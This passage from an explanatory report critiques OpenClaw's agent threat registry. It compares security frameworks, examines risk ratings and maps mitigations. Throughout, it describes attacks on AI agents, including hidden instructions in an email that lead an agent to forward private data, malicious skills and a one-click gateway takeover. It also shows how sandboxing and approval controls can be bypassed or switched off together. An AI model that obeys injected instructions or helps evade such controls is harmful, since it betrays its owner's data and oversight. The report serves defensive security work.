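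All three analyses appeared after the fix for the one-click takeover, yet neither the registry nor Huang's list describes a website getting in through the browser. The registry's entry on token theft covers tokens taken from configuration files. As a defense, OpenClaw recommends encrypting stored tokens, but that wouldn't have helped in the takeover, where the control page sent the token to the attacker. All three attack chains in the registry begin with a prompt injection, a poisoned page or a malicious skill. They therefore cover only attackers who work through the agent, the same limitation Levin saw in the defenses.

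Huang comes closer, with an attack chain that starts at the gateway, but treats accepting only local connections as a defense. Huang also lists guessing the gateway's token as a medium threat and says that failed attempts trigger rate limits and lockouts, so readers would have thought the threat was under control. Five days later, OpenClaw released the fix for the second takeover, a nearly identical attack in which a script could guess the gateway's password without limit.

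Project Feral errs in the other direction, stating that OpenClaw's command tool has no sandbox and no list of permitted commands. OpenClaw has both, although an ordinary single-user installation runs commands without them. Project Feral's page also advertises "10/10" coverage of the OWASP list, which requires only one threat under each entry, but the six public threats are labeled with only seven of the entries.

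### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

A larger comparison has a similar problem with the word "coverage". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks from 1 to 3 on each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and counted a threat as covered if the score was at least 2. OWASP's agentic guidance covered the most threats, at 65.3 percent, and ATLAS covered 52.8 percent.

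The percentages correspond to these numbers of threats:

| Framework | Score of 3 | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic guidance | 28 | 98 | 67 | 65.3% | 1.80 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 19 | 83 | 91 | 52.8% | 1.63 |

Most of the coverage comes from middling scores. OWASP's guidance received the top score for only 14.5 percent of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8 percent. Both average below 2, the minimum Nguyen and colleagues expected. Maintainers who see only OWASP's 65.3 percent coverage figure may therefore overestimate how well it deals with the threats.

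The abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of the nine threat categories, which can't be right under the study's own definition of coverage. Overall coverage is an average of the category figures, weighted by the number of threats in each. A framework that covered half or less of every category therefore couldn't cover more than half of the whole, but OWASP's guidance covers 65.3 percent and ATLAS covers 52.8 percent. The claim might be true if "coverage" in that sentence means a score of 3, or an average across all 16 frameworks, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say so there.

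A bigger weakness is how the threats were generated and checked. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model read an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and propose about 1,700 candidate threats. The abstract refers to validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with a certificate from NVIDIA. One person can remove obvious mistakes from a list that long but can hardly check each threat against working software.

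Some of the entries are hard to recognize as security threats. One is that a load balancer may send the same request to different copies of a program, and another is that tests of keyboard navigation can be unreliable. Both belong to non-determinism, the category with the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231. A low score on such entries may just mean that a framework's developers had sensible priorities.

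The selection of threats also affects the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to propose only threats that differ from those of single agents and from what NIST had already published. This instruction puts any NIST framework in the comparison at a disadvantage. It also makes the results less relevant to a home user with one assistant, and it would exclude the one-click takeover, which needs only one agent and an ordinary web flaw.

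The study is still useful as a long list of threats to consider when connecting several agents. For example, an approval screen may show one agent's harmless-sounding request but hide the payment that a second agent will make as a result. The scores are only weak grounds for choosing OWASP over ATLAS. OWASP leads by 24 threats, but 15 of those come from the difference in middling scores, where another scorer could easily have disagreed.

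### Choosing a framework

The one-click takeover and the three analyses are better guides to the choice, because they show what each framework draws attention to.

| Purpose | Framework | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a new or changed component | STRIDE per element | The diagram must include every program that can connect, including the browser. |
| Checking a registry for missing agent threats in one evening | OWASP agentic Top 10 | A matching heading doesn't mean that the registry covers every route. |
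| Learning how attackers combine steps, or what has happened to similar projects | ATLAS and its case studies | New attacks appear only after someone has documented them. |
| Reviewing logins, web pages and network connections | OWASP's API list or ATT&CK | These lists say little about the model. |
| Dividing a large review among several people | MAESTRO | The same threat may turn up in more than one layer. |

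For a small project, the best start is probably to apply STRIDE to the two or three most important connections, then check against the OWASP Top 10. STRIDE prompts the volunteer to look at the browser, and the OWASP list is a reminder of memory poisoning. Adding ATLAS to the OWASP list is likely to turn up fewer new threats, since both focus on AI and some of the same people worked on them. At that stage, ATLAS is more useful for its evidence, which can help a maintainer decide which known threats to take seriously.

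There is little direct evidence on how much a second framework adds. *STRIDE-AI* combines ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models and NIST's risk management framework in a six-phase procedure. In its one initial case study, the attack success rate fell from 80 to 15 percent after the mitigation phase. The mitigations worked, but the study had no single-framework comparison to show whether the combination was necessary. The trial of ThreMoLIA, the threat modeling tool built on GPT-5, is a little more encouraging, since the tool covered more flaws when its developers merged two sets of results.

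A volunteer can check whether the second framework is worth using by spending an hour applying it to one component, such as the gateway. If this produces a threat that needs a defense the project doesn't have, it makes sense to continue with the other components. If it produces only new labels for threats already in the registry, the maintainers will have more labels to keep up to date and no better protection. The time would be better spent looking for connections missing from the diagram.

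## Recording threats and rating their risk

After a volunteer finds a threat, someone has to record it in an entry that shows programmers which code it concerns and lets people rereading it a year later check whether it is still true. OpenClaw's entries do the first much better than the second.

### One entry, field by field

The hidden instruction in the school email falls under T-EXEC-002, indirect prompt injection. "EXEC" stands for the ATLAS tactic Execution, and the maintainers assign the number. The table summarizes the current entry from OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*.

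| Field | Content | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS ID | T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Correct |
| Description | An attacker puts malicious instructions in content that the agent fetches. | One sentence, with no outcome |
| Attack vector | Malicious web addresses, poisoned emails, compromised automated notifications | Covers both the school email and the form's web page |
| Affected components | Web fetching, email intake, other outside sources | Names the ways in, but not the tools that would do the damage |
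| Current mitigations | Random tags around outside content, clean-up of look-alike characters, a security notice, and the resistance of leading models | The last depends on the model provider |
| Residual risk | Depends on the model; leading models mostly respect the tags, but a persistent attacker can get past them | No level |
| Recommendation | Separate execution contexts for outside content | No link to any planned work |

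The entry has no step-by-step scenario. OpenClaw keeps its scenarios in separate attack chains, so a parent who reads only the entry won't learn that the chain for this threat ends with the agent sending data to the attacker.

In February, OpenClaw rated the residual risk of this threat High because the model might ignore the tags. The new wording is more informative, but it doesn't include a risk level that readers can compare with those of other threats.

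The neighboring entry, T-EXEC-001, gives success rates for direct prompt injection. OpenClaw reports that in a crowdsourced contest in 2026, attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 139 messages to the first model, or 8 to the second. OpenClaw also reports that attackers who adapt to the defenses still succeed more than 80 percent of the time. The entry cites no source for these figures, so readers can't check whether the contest resembled an OpenClaw installation.

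That entry's current mitigations include the rule that maintainers don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. This rule is not a mitigation, because it reduces the number of reports, not the number of attacks.

### What the entry lacks

A usable entry also needs an owner, the date someone last checked it, evidence and a test. OpenClaw names one person, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, as responsible for threat modeling across the project. Individual entries have no owners, so a contributor who rewrites the email code has no specific owner to tell.

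The February registry had one date for the whole document, and the current version has none. Even a document-wide date would be of limited use, because fixing a typo in one entry would make the other 21 look up to date.

Evidence for T-EXEC-002 was available when the maintainers wrote the entry. HiddenLayer had demonstrated its web page attack, which MITRE lists as AML.CS0051, the day before the February version. If the entry cited AML.CS0051, readers would know that researchers had made the attack work on this software.

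To test an agent, a maintainer could email a hidden instruction to a trial inbox and record whether the agent forwards anything. One run would be weak evidence, because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent resisted 600 independent attempts, the maintainer could be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.5 percent, but only for that wording, model and setup.

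More fields mean more upkeep, which volunteers may not manage. A project that can add only one field should probably add the test, since each run also produces a date and some evidence.

On its trust page, OpenClaw promised that each risk would come with attack examples, known gaps and recommendations for users. The entries do describe gaps, often candidly, but most of their recommendations are tasks for programmers.

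### What other projects write down

VirtualAgentics' *Threat Model* shows that a small project can keep a fuller record. Its first threat is an attacker who impersonates GitHub and feeds the software malicious code suggestions. The entry describes the attack in numbered steps and marks each mitigation as done or planned, often with the file and line of the relevant code. It rates the threat High and the residual risk Low, so readers can see how much the project thinks its defenses reduce the risk. Huang's analysis of OpenClaw for the Cloud Security Alliance also points to source files, but gives each threat only one severity rating. It rates malicious code in a skill Critical, and it isn't clear whether that rating accounts for the skill scanner listed as the mitigation.

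Line numbers in a threat model go out of date quickly. LangChain, a company that makes widely used open-source agent frameworks, considered a threat model for its Deep Agents software in March. The pull request *docs* (Kennedy, 2026) proposed a draft with six threats, each with preconditions, mitigations tied to lines of code, and a residual risk. A reviewer wanted the line numbers for entry points removed because there was "no way to keep these from drifting out of date". Naming the file and function instead would be a reasonable compromise.

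The reviewers also corrected substantive errors. One pointed out that a file-path setting listed among the protections "wasn't really done for security purposes". A mistake like this can stay in a registry for years if nobody who wrote the code reads the entry.

In April, in another pull request titled *docs*, Kennedy (2026) proposed threat models for two of LangChain's main packages. AI agents drafted them, and Kennedy reports validating every finding against the source code. The two documents record 14 threats and eight suspicions that turned out to be unfounded. Recording the unfounded suspicions is useful because it saves the next volunteer or automated scanner from investigating them again. Both pull requests were still proposals when the reviewers commented, so they are evidence of how people at LangChain wanted to record threats, not of an established registry.

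Apache Magpie (2026) is a set of skills that open-source maintainers use to handle security reports and releases. Its threat model consists mainly of 36 promises rather than threats. One promise is that Magpie drafts emails but never sends them. Each promise has an ID, the conditions under which it holds, the symptom of a violation and a severity. Another 17 entries list what Magpie does not promise, for example that the model will follow its instructions.

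Magpie also has most of what OpenClaw's entries lack. Its header ties the document to one exact version of the code. A tag on each promise shows whether it comes from a project document or from a maintainer who confirmed it in a stated month. The project lists events that require a revision, such as the addition of a new type of tool.

Magpie's maintainers also tested their draft by checking how they would have handled about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts under it. Three exclusions would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those exclusions. They also added five promises to fill gaps that the test exposed. According to Apache Magpie, the revised model would not lead them to dismiss any of the fixed problems. But they used the same cases to revise the model, so a fair test would need new ones. The first test was still useful because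 it found errors that a careful reading had missed.

NVIDIA organizes its record by control. Its *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* covers the security layer that NVIDIA puts around OpenClaw, and gives each setting's default, what the user can change and what happens if they do. This is not a threat registry, but it shows how the user's choices affect the risk, which OpenClaw's entries mostly don't. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* explains that NemoClaw delegates all application-layer security to OpenClaw, so anyone who installs NemoClaw still depends on OpenClaw's registry for that part.

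### Two registries with the same IDs

OpenClaw publishes a second threat list on its trust site. The site builds the page, OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, from threats.yaml, a data file in a repository that OpenClaw (2026) created on 6 February. The page lists 37 threats, including all 22 IDs from the documentation and 15 more.

The 15 threats include memory poisoning (T-PERSIST-005, rated Medium), financial fraud, and manipulation of the prompts that ask a user to approve a command. Someone at the project had thought of memory poisoning, so its absence from the documentation is partly a failure to publish. Neither list covers a website that reaches the gateway through the owner's browser.

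Some IDs have different meanings in the two lists. In the documentation, T-PERSIST-001 refers to installing a malicious skill. On the trust site, it refers to a skill that maintains an attacker's access, and installing a malicious skill is T-ACCESS-004. Two maintainers discussing T-PERSIST-001 could be talking about different threats.

A data file makes some errors easier to prevent. For example, a script can reject an entry with no rating. Every threat on the trust site has a rating, while the documentation's risk matrix leaves out nine threats. But a script only catches errors that someone has written a check for, and the trust site still assigns four threats to T0009, an ATLAS technique ID that doesn't exist.

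The GitHub user thebenignhacker also proposed eight additions to the data file, based on a review of the code, in *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit*. The proposal had better evidence than most of the existing entries. Each addition had a status, and the six marked as fixed linked to the change that fixed them. The proposal was still open in April.

Several of the eight are vulnerabilities, though, such as WhatsApp credentials stored in a file that any user of the computer could read. It would be better to keep one lasting entry for the theft of stored credentials and list such flaws under it as evidence. Otherwise the registry becomes a second, incomplete list of advisories.

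A project's scope policy is a poor substitute for a registry because it lists what the maintainers won't accept as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's policy excludes prompt injection, so someone who read only the policy might not realize that the project gives it the highest possible risk rating. At LangChain, Kennedy's March draft also placed prompt injection out of scope, and one reviewer asked why, since it affects so many other components. Kennedy replied that LangChain doesn't restrict which models developers use and so can't make guarantees about them. That is a good reason to reject a bug report, but not to leave the threat out of a list meant to inform users.

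Shared catalogs such as ATLAS can show that an attack has worked somewhere, but not whether a particular project's current defenses would stop it. A registry entry should therefore link to the catalog for evidence and keep its own record of the defenses. OpenClaw has two lists in circulation, and the simplest fix would be to generate both pages from one data file.

### Likelihood times impact

Most registries rate a threat by combining how likely it is with how much harm it would do. In the simplest version, the analyst scores both on a scale, such as 1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high and 4 for critical, and multiplies the scores. A malicious skill with high likelihood and critical impact would score 12. A stranger intercepting a pairing code, with low likelihood and high impact, would score 3.

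The scores are less exact than they look. On this scale, a threat with high likelihood and high impact scores 9 and outranks one with medium likelihood and critical impact, which scores 8. Though neither threat has changed, the order reverses if critical counts as 5 instead of 4.

OpenClaw avoids numbers and uses a written rubric. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* gives two ways for a threat to reach each of the top three levels:

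- **Critical:** full system compromise, or high likelihood with critical impact.
- **High:** significant damage is likely, or medium likelihood with critical impact.
- **Medium:** moderate risk, or low likelihood with high impact.
- **Low:** unlikely, with limited impact.

The rubric doesn't define likelihood. The term could mean the chance that someone tries the attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the chance that a given user suffers harm this year. For direct prompt injection, an attempt may be close to certain while the chance that it succeeds is 0.5 percent.

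### Re-rating OpenClaw's matrix

OpenClaw rates the likelihood and impact of 13 of the 22 threats in its documentation. The next table groups these 13 by their combination of likelihood and impact, and compares their published risk levels with the rubric.

| Likelihood and impact | Threats | Published level | Level in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, critical | 2 | Critical | Critical |
| Medium, critical | 2 | One Critical, one High | High |
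| High, high | 1 | High | Not given |
| Medium, high | 3 | High | Not given |
| High, medium | 2 | One High, one Medium | Not given |
| Low, high | 3 | Medium | Medium |

The rubric sets a risk level for only three of the six combinations of likelihood and impact that the maintainers used, and they gave two of the combinations different levels for different threats. Credential harvesting by a skill (T-EXFIL-003) is rated Critical and unauthorized command execution (T-IMPACT-001) is rated High, although both have medium likelihood and critical impact. Resource exhaustion (T-IMPACT-002) is rated High and evasion of the marketplace's checks on skills (T-EVADE-001) is rated Medium, although both have high likelihood and medium impact.

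If the likelihood and impact ratings are right and only the fixed combinations count, one threat moves. Credential harvesting drops from Critical to High.

The rubric also rates any full system compromise as Critical. T-IMPACT-001, in which an attacker runs any command on the user's computer, is a clear case and should rise to Critical. Credential harvesting could stay at Critical if the stolen credentials would give the attacker control of the computer. Otherwise, it would drop to T-IMPACT-001's current rating.

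| Threat | Published level | Re-rated level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-IMPACT-001, command execution | High | Critical | Full system compromise |
| T-EXFIL-003, credential harvesting | Critical | High | Medium likelihood, critical impact; Critical only if it leads to full compromise |
| T-EVADE-001, evasion of skill checks | Medium | High | Same combination as T-IMPACT-002, though the rubric doesn't give a level |
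| T-PERSIST-002, poisoned skill update | Medium | Medium or Critical | Low likelihood, high impact; but the skill runs with the agent's full privileges |

The poisoned update shows a fault in the rubric. A malicious update to a popular skill gives the attacker the same powers as a skill that was malicious from the start, so the full-compromise rule makes it Critical, however unlikely it is. The same would apply to a bypass of command approval. If the maintainers applied the rule consistently, so many threats would be Critical that the label would no longer help them decide what to fix first. They could solve this by removing the rule and assigning a level to every combination of likelihood and impact, including low likelihood with critical impact.

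OpenClaw's other documents support two of these changes. The trust site lists command execution as Critical and evasion of skill checks as High. OpenClaw's timetable for vulnerability reports also puts remote code execution (an outsider running code on the machine) in the Critical group. However, the trust site still lists credential harvesting as Critical.

The disagreement goes back to the first version. Each February entry had its own residual risk level, which matches the level on the trust site for all 22 threats. The residual level is higher than the matrix level for three threats: command execution, evasion of skill checks and poisoned updates. This can't be right whether the matrix shows risk before or after mitigations, because residual risk can't be greater than the risk before mitigations and should equal the risk after them.

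All 13 rows of the matrix are the same as they were in February. The maintainers have since added code scanning and model review to the marketplace, which might lower the likelihood that a malicious skill gets past the checks. They have also rewritten the entry on direct prompt injection so that its risk depends on the model, but the matrix still lists it as Critical for everyone. The ratings are ten months old, so calculating risk from them consistently wouldn't help much.

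The medium likelihood for command execution is also doubtful. In February, OpenClaw described the attack as prompt injection combined with a way around command approval. An ordinary single-user installation has no approval step, so a successful prompt injection may be enough. The likelihood for the parent is then closer to that of prompt injection, which the maintainers rate as high. That would make the threat Critical even without the full-compromise rule.

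### The nine unranked threats

In the February entries, one of the nine threats missing from the matrix had a High residual risk, six had Medium and two had Low. The High one is tool argument injection (T-EXEC-003), in which the attacker changes the details of an action the agent was already going to take, such as the recipient of a message. OpenClaw still rates its residual risk High because the main defense "relies on user judgment".

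Configuration tampering (T-PERSIST-003) is also missing. Its February entry listed the residual risk as Medium because an attacker would need local access. The one-click takeover, which OpenClaw had fixed a few days earlier, showed that local access wasn't always needed, so the maintainers should have reconsidered the rating.

Leaving threats unranked is reasonable if the maintainers haven't assessed them. But the matrix doesn't list them as unassessed, so a reader who starts there will probably assume that its 13 threats are the only ones.

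### Other ways to rate

Magpie rates severity by consequence alone. For example, credential theft and code running outside the sandbox are critical, and a silently skipped safety check is medium. Maintainers therefore don't have to guess how often an attack will happen, which suits a new project with no record of incidents. But the method barely distinguishes among the worst threats. At least six of OpenClaw's 13 threats would be critical on Magpie's scale, including token theft and the poisoned update.

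The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used to give the one-click takeover its 8.8, is more detailed but made for specific flaws. Scorers have to decide, for instance, whether an attack works over a network and whether a user has to do something first. Those questions have clear answers for a flaw in the control page, but not for a threat as broad as "a web page carries hidden instructions". The score also depends on how people will use the software. In the Deep Agents review, Kennedy notes that CVSS scores a library for its worst-case use, whereas a finished application should be secure in most cases. OpenClaw is an application that other products also build on, so the same flaw could justify two scores.

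OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, builds on CVSS by adding factors for agents, such as autonomy, use of tools and memory. These factors could help a company compare an OpenClaw flaw with one in ordinary office software. They would be less useful for ranking threats within one registry, because a factor that describes the whole agent raises every threat's score and leaves the order much the same.

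A maintainer can't tell from a whole product's scores which threat to work on, though a buyer might use them to compare agents. Adversa AI's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's page, gives NemoClaw 8.18 for attack surface, 5.88 for blast radius (how far damage could spread) and 4 for defense controls, with an overall score of 4.32. These scores are also easy to misread. The 4 for defense controls is labeled "High", which presumably means high risk, not strong defenses.

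A volunteer registry would probably work better if it recorded consequence and evidence separately. Consequence can follow a short list like Magpie's, and evidence can use ATLAS's three maturity labels. Maintainers could then check two facts instead of guessing a likelihood. This method would also bring up threats that OpenClaw's matrix hides. One is sending messages that contain private data (T-EXFIL-002), which is what would happen to the parent in the school email attack. The matrix gives it no rating, although ATLAS records that attackers have used the matching technique in a real incident.

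## Mapping mitigations onto threats

The February version of OpenClaw's registry listed at least one current mitigation for 18 of its 22 threats, which made the software look better protected than it was. The mitigations included a sandbox that owners had to turn on themselves, a filter that detected suspicious messages but let them through, and approval prompts that worked only if somebody read them. A useful mapping lets readers tell which controls would stop an attack on their own computer.

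### Five questions for each threat

A maintainer can map a threat by answering five questions:

1. What is the control? The name should be specific enough for a programmer to find the code.
2. Where does the software enforce it? A notice in the model's input works only if the model obeys it. A check in the gateway works whatever the model decides, and a container can limit a command that has already passed the gateway.
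3. Is it on by default? The answer should name the setting and its value in a new installation.
4. What does it leave open?
5. Which test shows that it works?

Owners can easily misjudge what a control leaves open. For example, OpenClaw's owners can forbid tools by name, but an agent denied the tools for writing and editing files can still change files if it can run commands. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the policy doesn't look inside commands.

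The table applies the questions to T-EXFIL-002, the threat behind the school email attack. The last column covers the control OpenClaw recommended for this threat in February, which is to ask the owner before the agent messages a new recipient.

| Question | OpenClaw's February entry | Fuller answer for the recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Outbound messaging gating" | The gateway asks the parent before the agent messages someone new. |
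| Where enforced | Not stated | In the gateway, so the model can't skip it |
| On by default | Not stated | No, because it is only a proposal |
| What it leaves open | "Gating may be bypassed" | The parent may approve without reading, or the agent may send the data through a web request. |
| Test | None | Email a trial inbox a hidden instruction to forward messages to a new address. The control passes if nothing leaves before the parent answers. |

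### Five states of a control

A heading such as "current mitigations" can cover anything from a switched-off feature to a defense that has survived serious attack, so a registry should distinguish five states of mitigation.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has recommended it. | A list of web addresses that OpenClaw's agent may fetch |
| Built | The code exists. | OpenClaw's Docker sandbox |
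| On by default | A new installation uses it without any action by the owner. | The block on plugin installs with critical scan findings, introduced in March |
| Tested | A repeatable test shows that it does what its programmers intended. | A sandboxed command tries to read the owner's home folder and fails. |
| Shown to hold | People who know how it works have tried to defeat it, and their success rate is known. | A contest in which attackers see the defense before they start |

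The last two examples are hypothetical because OpenClaw doesn't link its recommendations to tests. A control can pass every test and be off by default, so recording each state separately is better than giving one overall status.

### R-001 to R-010

OpenClaw's February registry ended with ten numbered recommendations. By late November, OpenClaw had removed R-001, marked R-008 as implemented in the core software, and left the other eight open. Version 2.0, released in between, included about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever merged. Its release notes, *v2026.8.1*, also describe progress on R-006 and R-010.

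| ID | Recommendation | Threats | State in November | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-001 | Finish connecting the marketplace to VirusTotal | T-PERSIST-001 malicious skill; T-EVADE-001 evasion of skill checks | Built, but needs an API key | New kinds of disguised code |
| R-002 | Run skills in a sandbox | T-PERSIST-001; T-EXFIL-003 credential harvesting | Proposed | An installed skill has the agent's privileges. |
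| R-003 | Check the model's output before sensitive actions | T-EXEC-001 direct and T-EXEC-002 indirect prompt injection | Proposed | A manipulated model can still request a harmful action. |
| R-004 | Limit messages from each sender | T-IMPACT-002 resource exhaustion | Proposed | One sender can use up the owner's credit with the model provider. |
| R-005 | Encrypt stored tokens | T-ACCESS-003 token theft | Proposed | Programs running as the owner can read the tokens. |
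| R-006 | Improve approval prompts and the command check | T-EXEC-004 bypass of command approval | Partly built | An approved script may behave differently if software it depends on changes. |
| R-007 | Restrict which web addresses the agent may fetch | T-EXFIL-001 data theft through web requests | Proposed | The agent can send data to outside sites. |
| R-008 | Verify senders' identities | T-ACCESS-002 spoofing of a permitted sender | Partly built | Individual channels still have to adopt the new checks. |
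| R-009 | Detect changes to the configuration | T-PERSIST-003 configuration tampering | Proposed | Someone who can write to the files can change the settings. |
| R-010 | Sign skill updates and fix their versions | T-PERSIST-002 poisoned skill update | Partly built | Signing is still only a proposal. |

Skill installs from GitHub through ClawHub now have to name one exact version of the code, rather than a label that its publisher can later point to different code. This is progress on R-010, but OpenClaw's wording for R-010 hasn't changed since February, so anyone relying on the registry would miss it.

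A feature can also be related to a threat without doing much to mitigate it. Version 2.0 added a store for passwords and keys that can put a credential into an approved web request without showing it to the model. This should help when an attacker tries to talk the agent into revealing a password. But OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the stored values, so the store offers little protection against malware that copies the files, and R-005 is still needed.

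The numbered recommendations in the November list address only 11 of the 22 threats, although OpenClaw had suggested something for each of the other 11 in its February entries.

| Threat without a numbered recommendation | Suggestion in the February entry |
|---|---|
| T-RECON-001, finding exposed gateways | Document secure deployment; limit the rate of discovery requests |
| T-RECON-002, finding accounts run by an agent | Consider varying response times |
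| T-ACCESS-001, interception of a pairing code | Shorten the pairing period; add a confirmation step |
| T-EXEC-003, tool argument injection | Validate the details of each tool call |
| T-EVADE-001, evasion of skill checks | Analyze how skills behave and how their code is structured |
| T-EVADE-002, escape from the content wrapper | Use several layers of wrapping; check the output |
| T-DISC-001, listing the agent's tools | Consider controls on which tools are visible |
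| T-DISC-002, extracting data from a session | Remove sensitive data from the model's input |
| T-EXFIL-002, sending messages that contain private data | Ask before messaging new recipients |
| T-IMPACT-001, unauthorized command execution | Use the sandbox by default; improve approval prompts |
| T-IMPACT-003, reputation damage | Filter output; give users more control |

The most serious omission is T-IMPACT-001, in which an attacker runs commands on the owner's computer. "Default to sandbox" would directly address this threat, but it never got a number, and the sandbox is still off by default. R-003 and R-006 might interrupt such an attack earlier, but R-006 concerns approval prompts, which an ordinary single-user installation doesn't use.

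T-EVADE-001 disappeared from the list when the maintainers removed R-001, its only numbered recommendation. They had finished the planned work, but OpenClaw still states that its pattern scanning can miss sufficiently new disguises. Before removing a completed recommendation, maintainers should check whether the threat needs another one.

The list also shows few working defenses against a poisoned web page. In OpenClaw's attack chain for this case, the agent follows the page's instructions and then sends data out through a web request. R-003 would address the first step and R-007 the second, but both are still proposals. For now, the parent depends mostly on the tags around the page and the model's own resistance to the page's instructions.

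*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 mitigations suggested in Reddit discussions of OpenClaw's security into seven groups. Five overlap with the numbered recommendations: isolation, supply-chain review, credential management, human approval and network restriction. The other two, monitoring and least-privilege access, have no clear counterpart. Both would be reasonable additions, although the study records only what people recommended, not whether it worked.

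### Three controls since February

Marketplace scanning has changed the most. In February, OpenClaw used seven text patterns to check a skill's name, description and file paths. One pattern looked for words such as "password" and "token", so it would match a legitimate password manager and miss a malicious skill that left those words out. OpenClaw itself rated this check's effectiveness as low.

The marketplace has since added code scanning, model review and VirusTotal, and a separate check runs on the user's computer. According to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, a copy of the project's release notes, a critical finding or a failed scan began blocking plugin installs by default at the end of March. Users can override the block.

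The code for R-001 exists, but whether it protects anyone depends on the operator, who must supply API keys or settings for the model review and VirusTotal. The operator is presumably whoever runs the marketplace, so an ordinary user can't easily check the configuration.

Sender identity checks are partly built. In February, the goal of R-008 was to verify senders cryptographically where a channel allowed it. By November, OpenClaw had built a shared way to grade how reliably a channel identifies its senders. This is a more modest goal, because grading the evidence of a sender's identity doesn't make that evidence stronger.

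Each channel still has to adopt the grading, and other parts of the software still have to use the result. OpenClaw's earlier identity flaws were in the channel adapters, each of which had its own checks. Most of the protection will therefore come from the work on individual channels, so "Implemented in core" overstates how close the mitigation is to finished.

Skill sandboxing is still a proposal. The software does have a general sandbox for the agent's tools, and the two are easy to confuse.

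### Is the Docker sandbox on by default?

A new OpenClaw installation runs the agent's commands directly on the owner's computer. But OpenClaw's November threat model labels the tool boundary "Docker sandbox (default) or host (exec approvals)", so most readers would assume that the commands run by default in Docker, a program that isolates other software in containers. The February label had the same two options without the word "default", and adding it made the label more misleading.

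The mistake probably comes from confusing two settings of the same control. The *mode* determines which sessions use a sandbox, and it defaults to off. The *backend* determines which software provides the sandbox, and it defaults to Docker. A July version of OpenClaw's sandboxing guide describes Docker as the default backend "once sandboxing is enabled". OpenClaw's *Configuration* page lists the same two defaults in September, after the release of version 2.0.

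This is consistent with the release notes for 2.0, which state that "Direct execution remains the default". The notes most likely refer to the same general sandbox as the threat model. They also mention an "untrusted-code sandbox" for preparing code from outside contributors, but don't explain whether this sandbox uses the same settings.

One exception is shared installations, where an administrator can give some users a role that requires a sandbox. OpenClaw then won't run those users' commands if it can't create one. This doesn't affect a parent who uses the software alone with the default settings.

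OpenClaw's short example for turning on the sandbox uses the mode "non-main", which leaves the agent's main session on the host. A parent who copied it could still be running the school job without a sandbox. The mode "all" covers every session. Anyone who installed OpenClaw through npm, a tool for installing JavaScript software, must build the container image before turning on the sandbox.

The default container has read-only system files and no access to the agent's usual workspace or the network. A command that downloads the permission form would therefore fail. If the parent gives the container network access, the download works, but a malicious command can then send data out too.

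This sandbox would also reduce the harm from a malicious skill, because commands inside it don't inherit the host's environment variables, where people often keep keys. But it separates the agent's tools from the computer, whereas R-002 would separate the skill from the agent. If a skill needs an API key, the key has to be inside the container. By default, all of an agent's sessions share one container, so another skill's code could read the key.

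### Controls that share a weakness

A registry can list one control against several threats, which makes the defenses look more numerous than they are. In February, OpenClaw relied on three controls for eight of its threats.

| Control | Listed against | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and a notice around outside content | Direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, escape from the wrapper | The model may follow the content anyway. |
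| Command approval | Tool argument injection, bypass of command approval, command execution | The owner may approve without reading, or the prompts may be off. |
| File permissions | Token theft, configuration tampering | A program running as the owner has the owner's access. |

Two of the entries are circular because they list the wrapper as the defense against escaping the wrapper, and command approval as the defense against bypassing command approval. For each entry, a maintainer should ask what would still protect the user if the attack succeeded.

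Some controls only detect an attack. In February, OpenClaw looked for suspicious patterns in chat messages but didn't block the messages that contained them. Detection can help an owner investigate afterwards or stop a slow attack. It won't stop an agent that forwards ten messages within seconds, so a registry should list detection controls separately from blocking controls.

Approval prompts depend on the owner's attention. Version 2.0 improves them by tying each approval to the exact command and, for scripts, to the contents the owner reviewed. Owners can also approve a recurring task once, which should reduce the number of prompts they accept out of habit. But they can now answer prompts on an Apple Watch, where a long command is presumably hard to read.

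Controls can also fail together. OpenClaw listed both the sandbox and command approval as defenses against unauthorized command execution. Its "elevated" setting lets permitted users run commands outside an ordinary sandbox, and the "full" version of that setting also skips approval for the rest of the session. The one-click takeover likewise used one stolen token to turn off both protections.

Two mitigations can stop far fewer attacks if a single setting turns both off. If the sandbox and the approval prompts each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, one attack in 100 gets past both. But if one attack in 20 can also reach a setting that turns both off, about six in 100 succeed.

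Real installations can lack several controls at once. Akhond and colleagues describe a Reddit post that reported an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and too little logging. They did not check whether the reports they collected described exploitable flaws, but careless configuration could have caused all four problems in this one.

### How well the controls work

In November, OpenClaw rated two of its marketplace controls, code scanning and the model's review, "Medium-High", and a third, VirusTotal, "High when enabled". It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of them, so readers can't tell how many malicious skills get through.

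In Zhang and colleagues' tests of source-code scanners, the better scanner missed about a quarter of the known flaws, even with rules written for OpenClaw. A marketplace scanner could do worse, because those flaws were accidental ones in the framework, while someone writing a malicious skill tries to hide what the code does. However, a marketplace scanner also looks for different patterns, which is an advantage.

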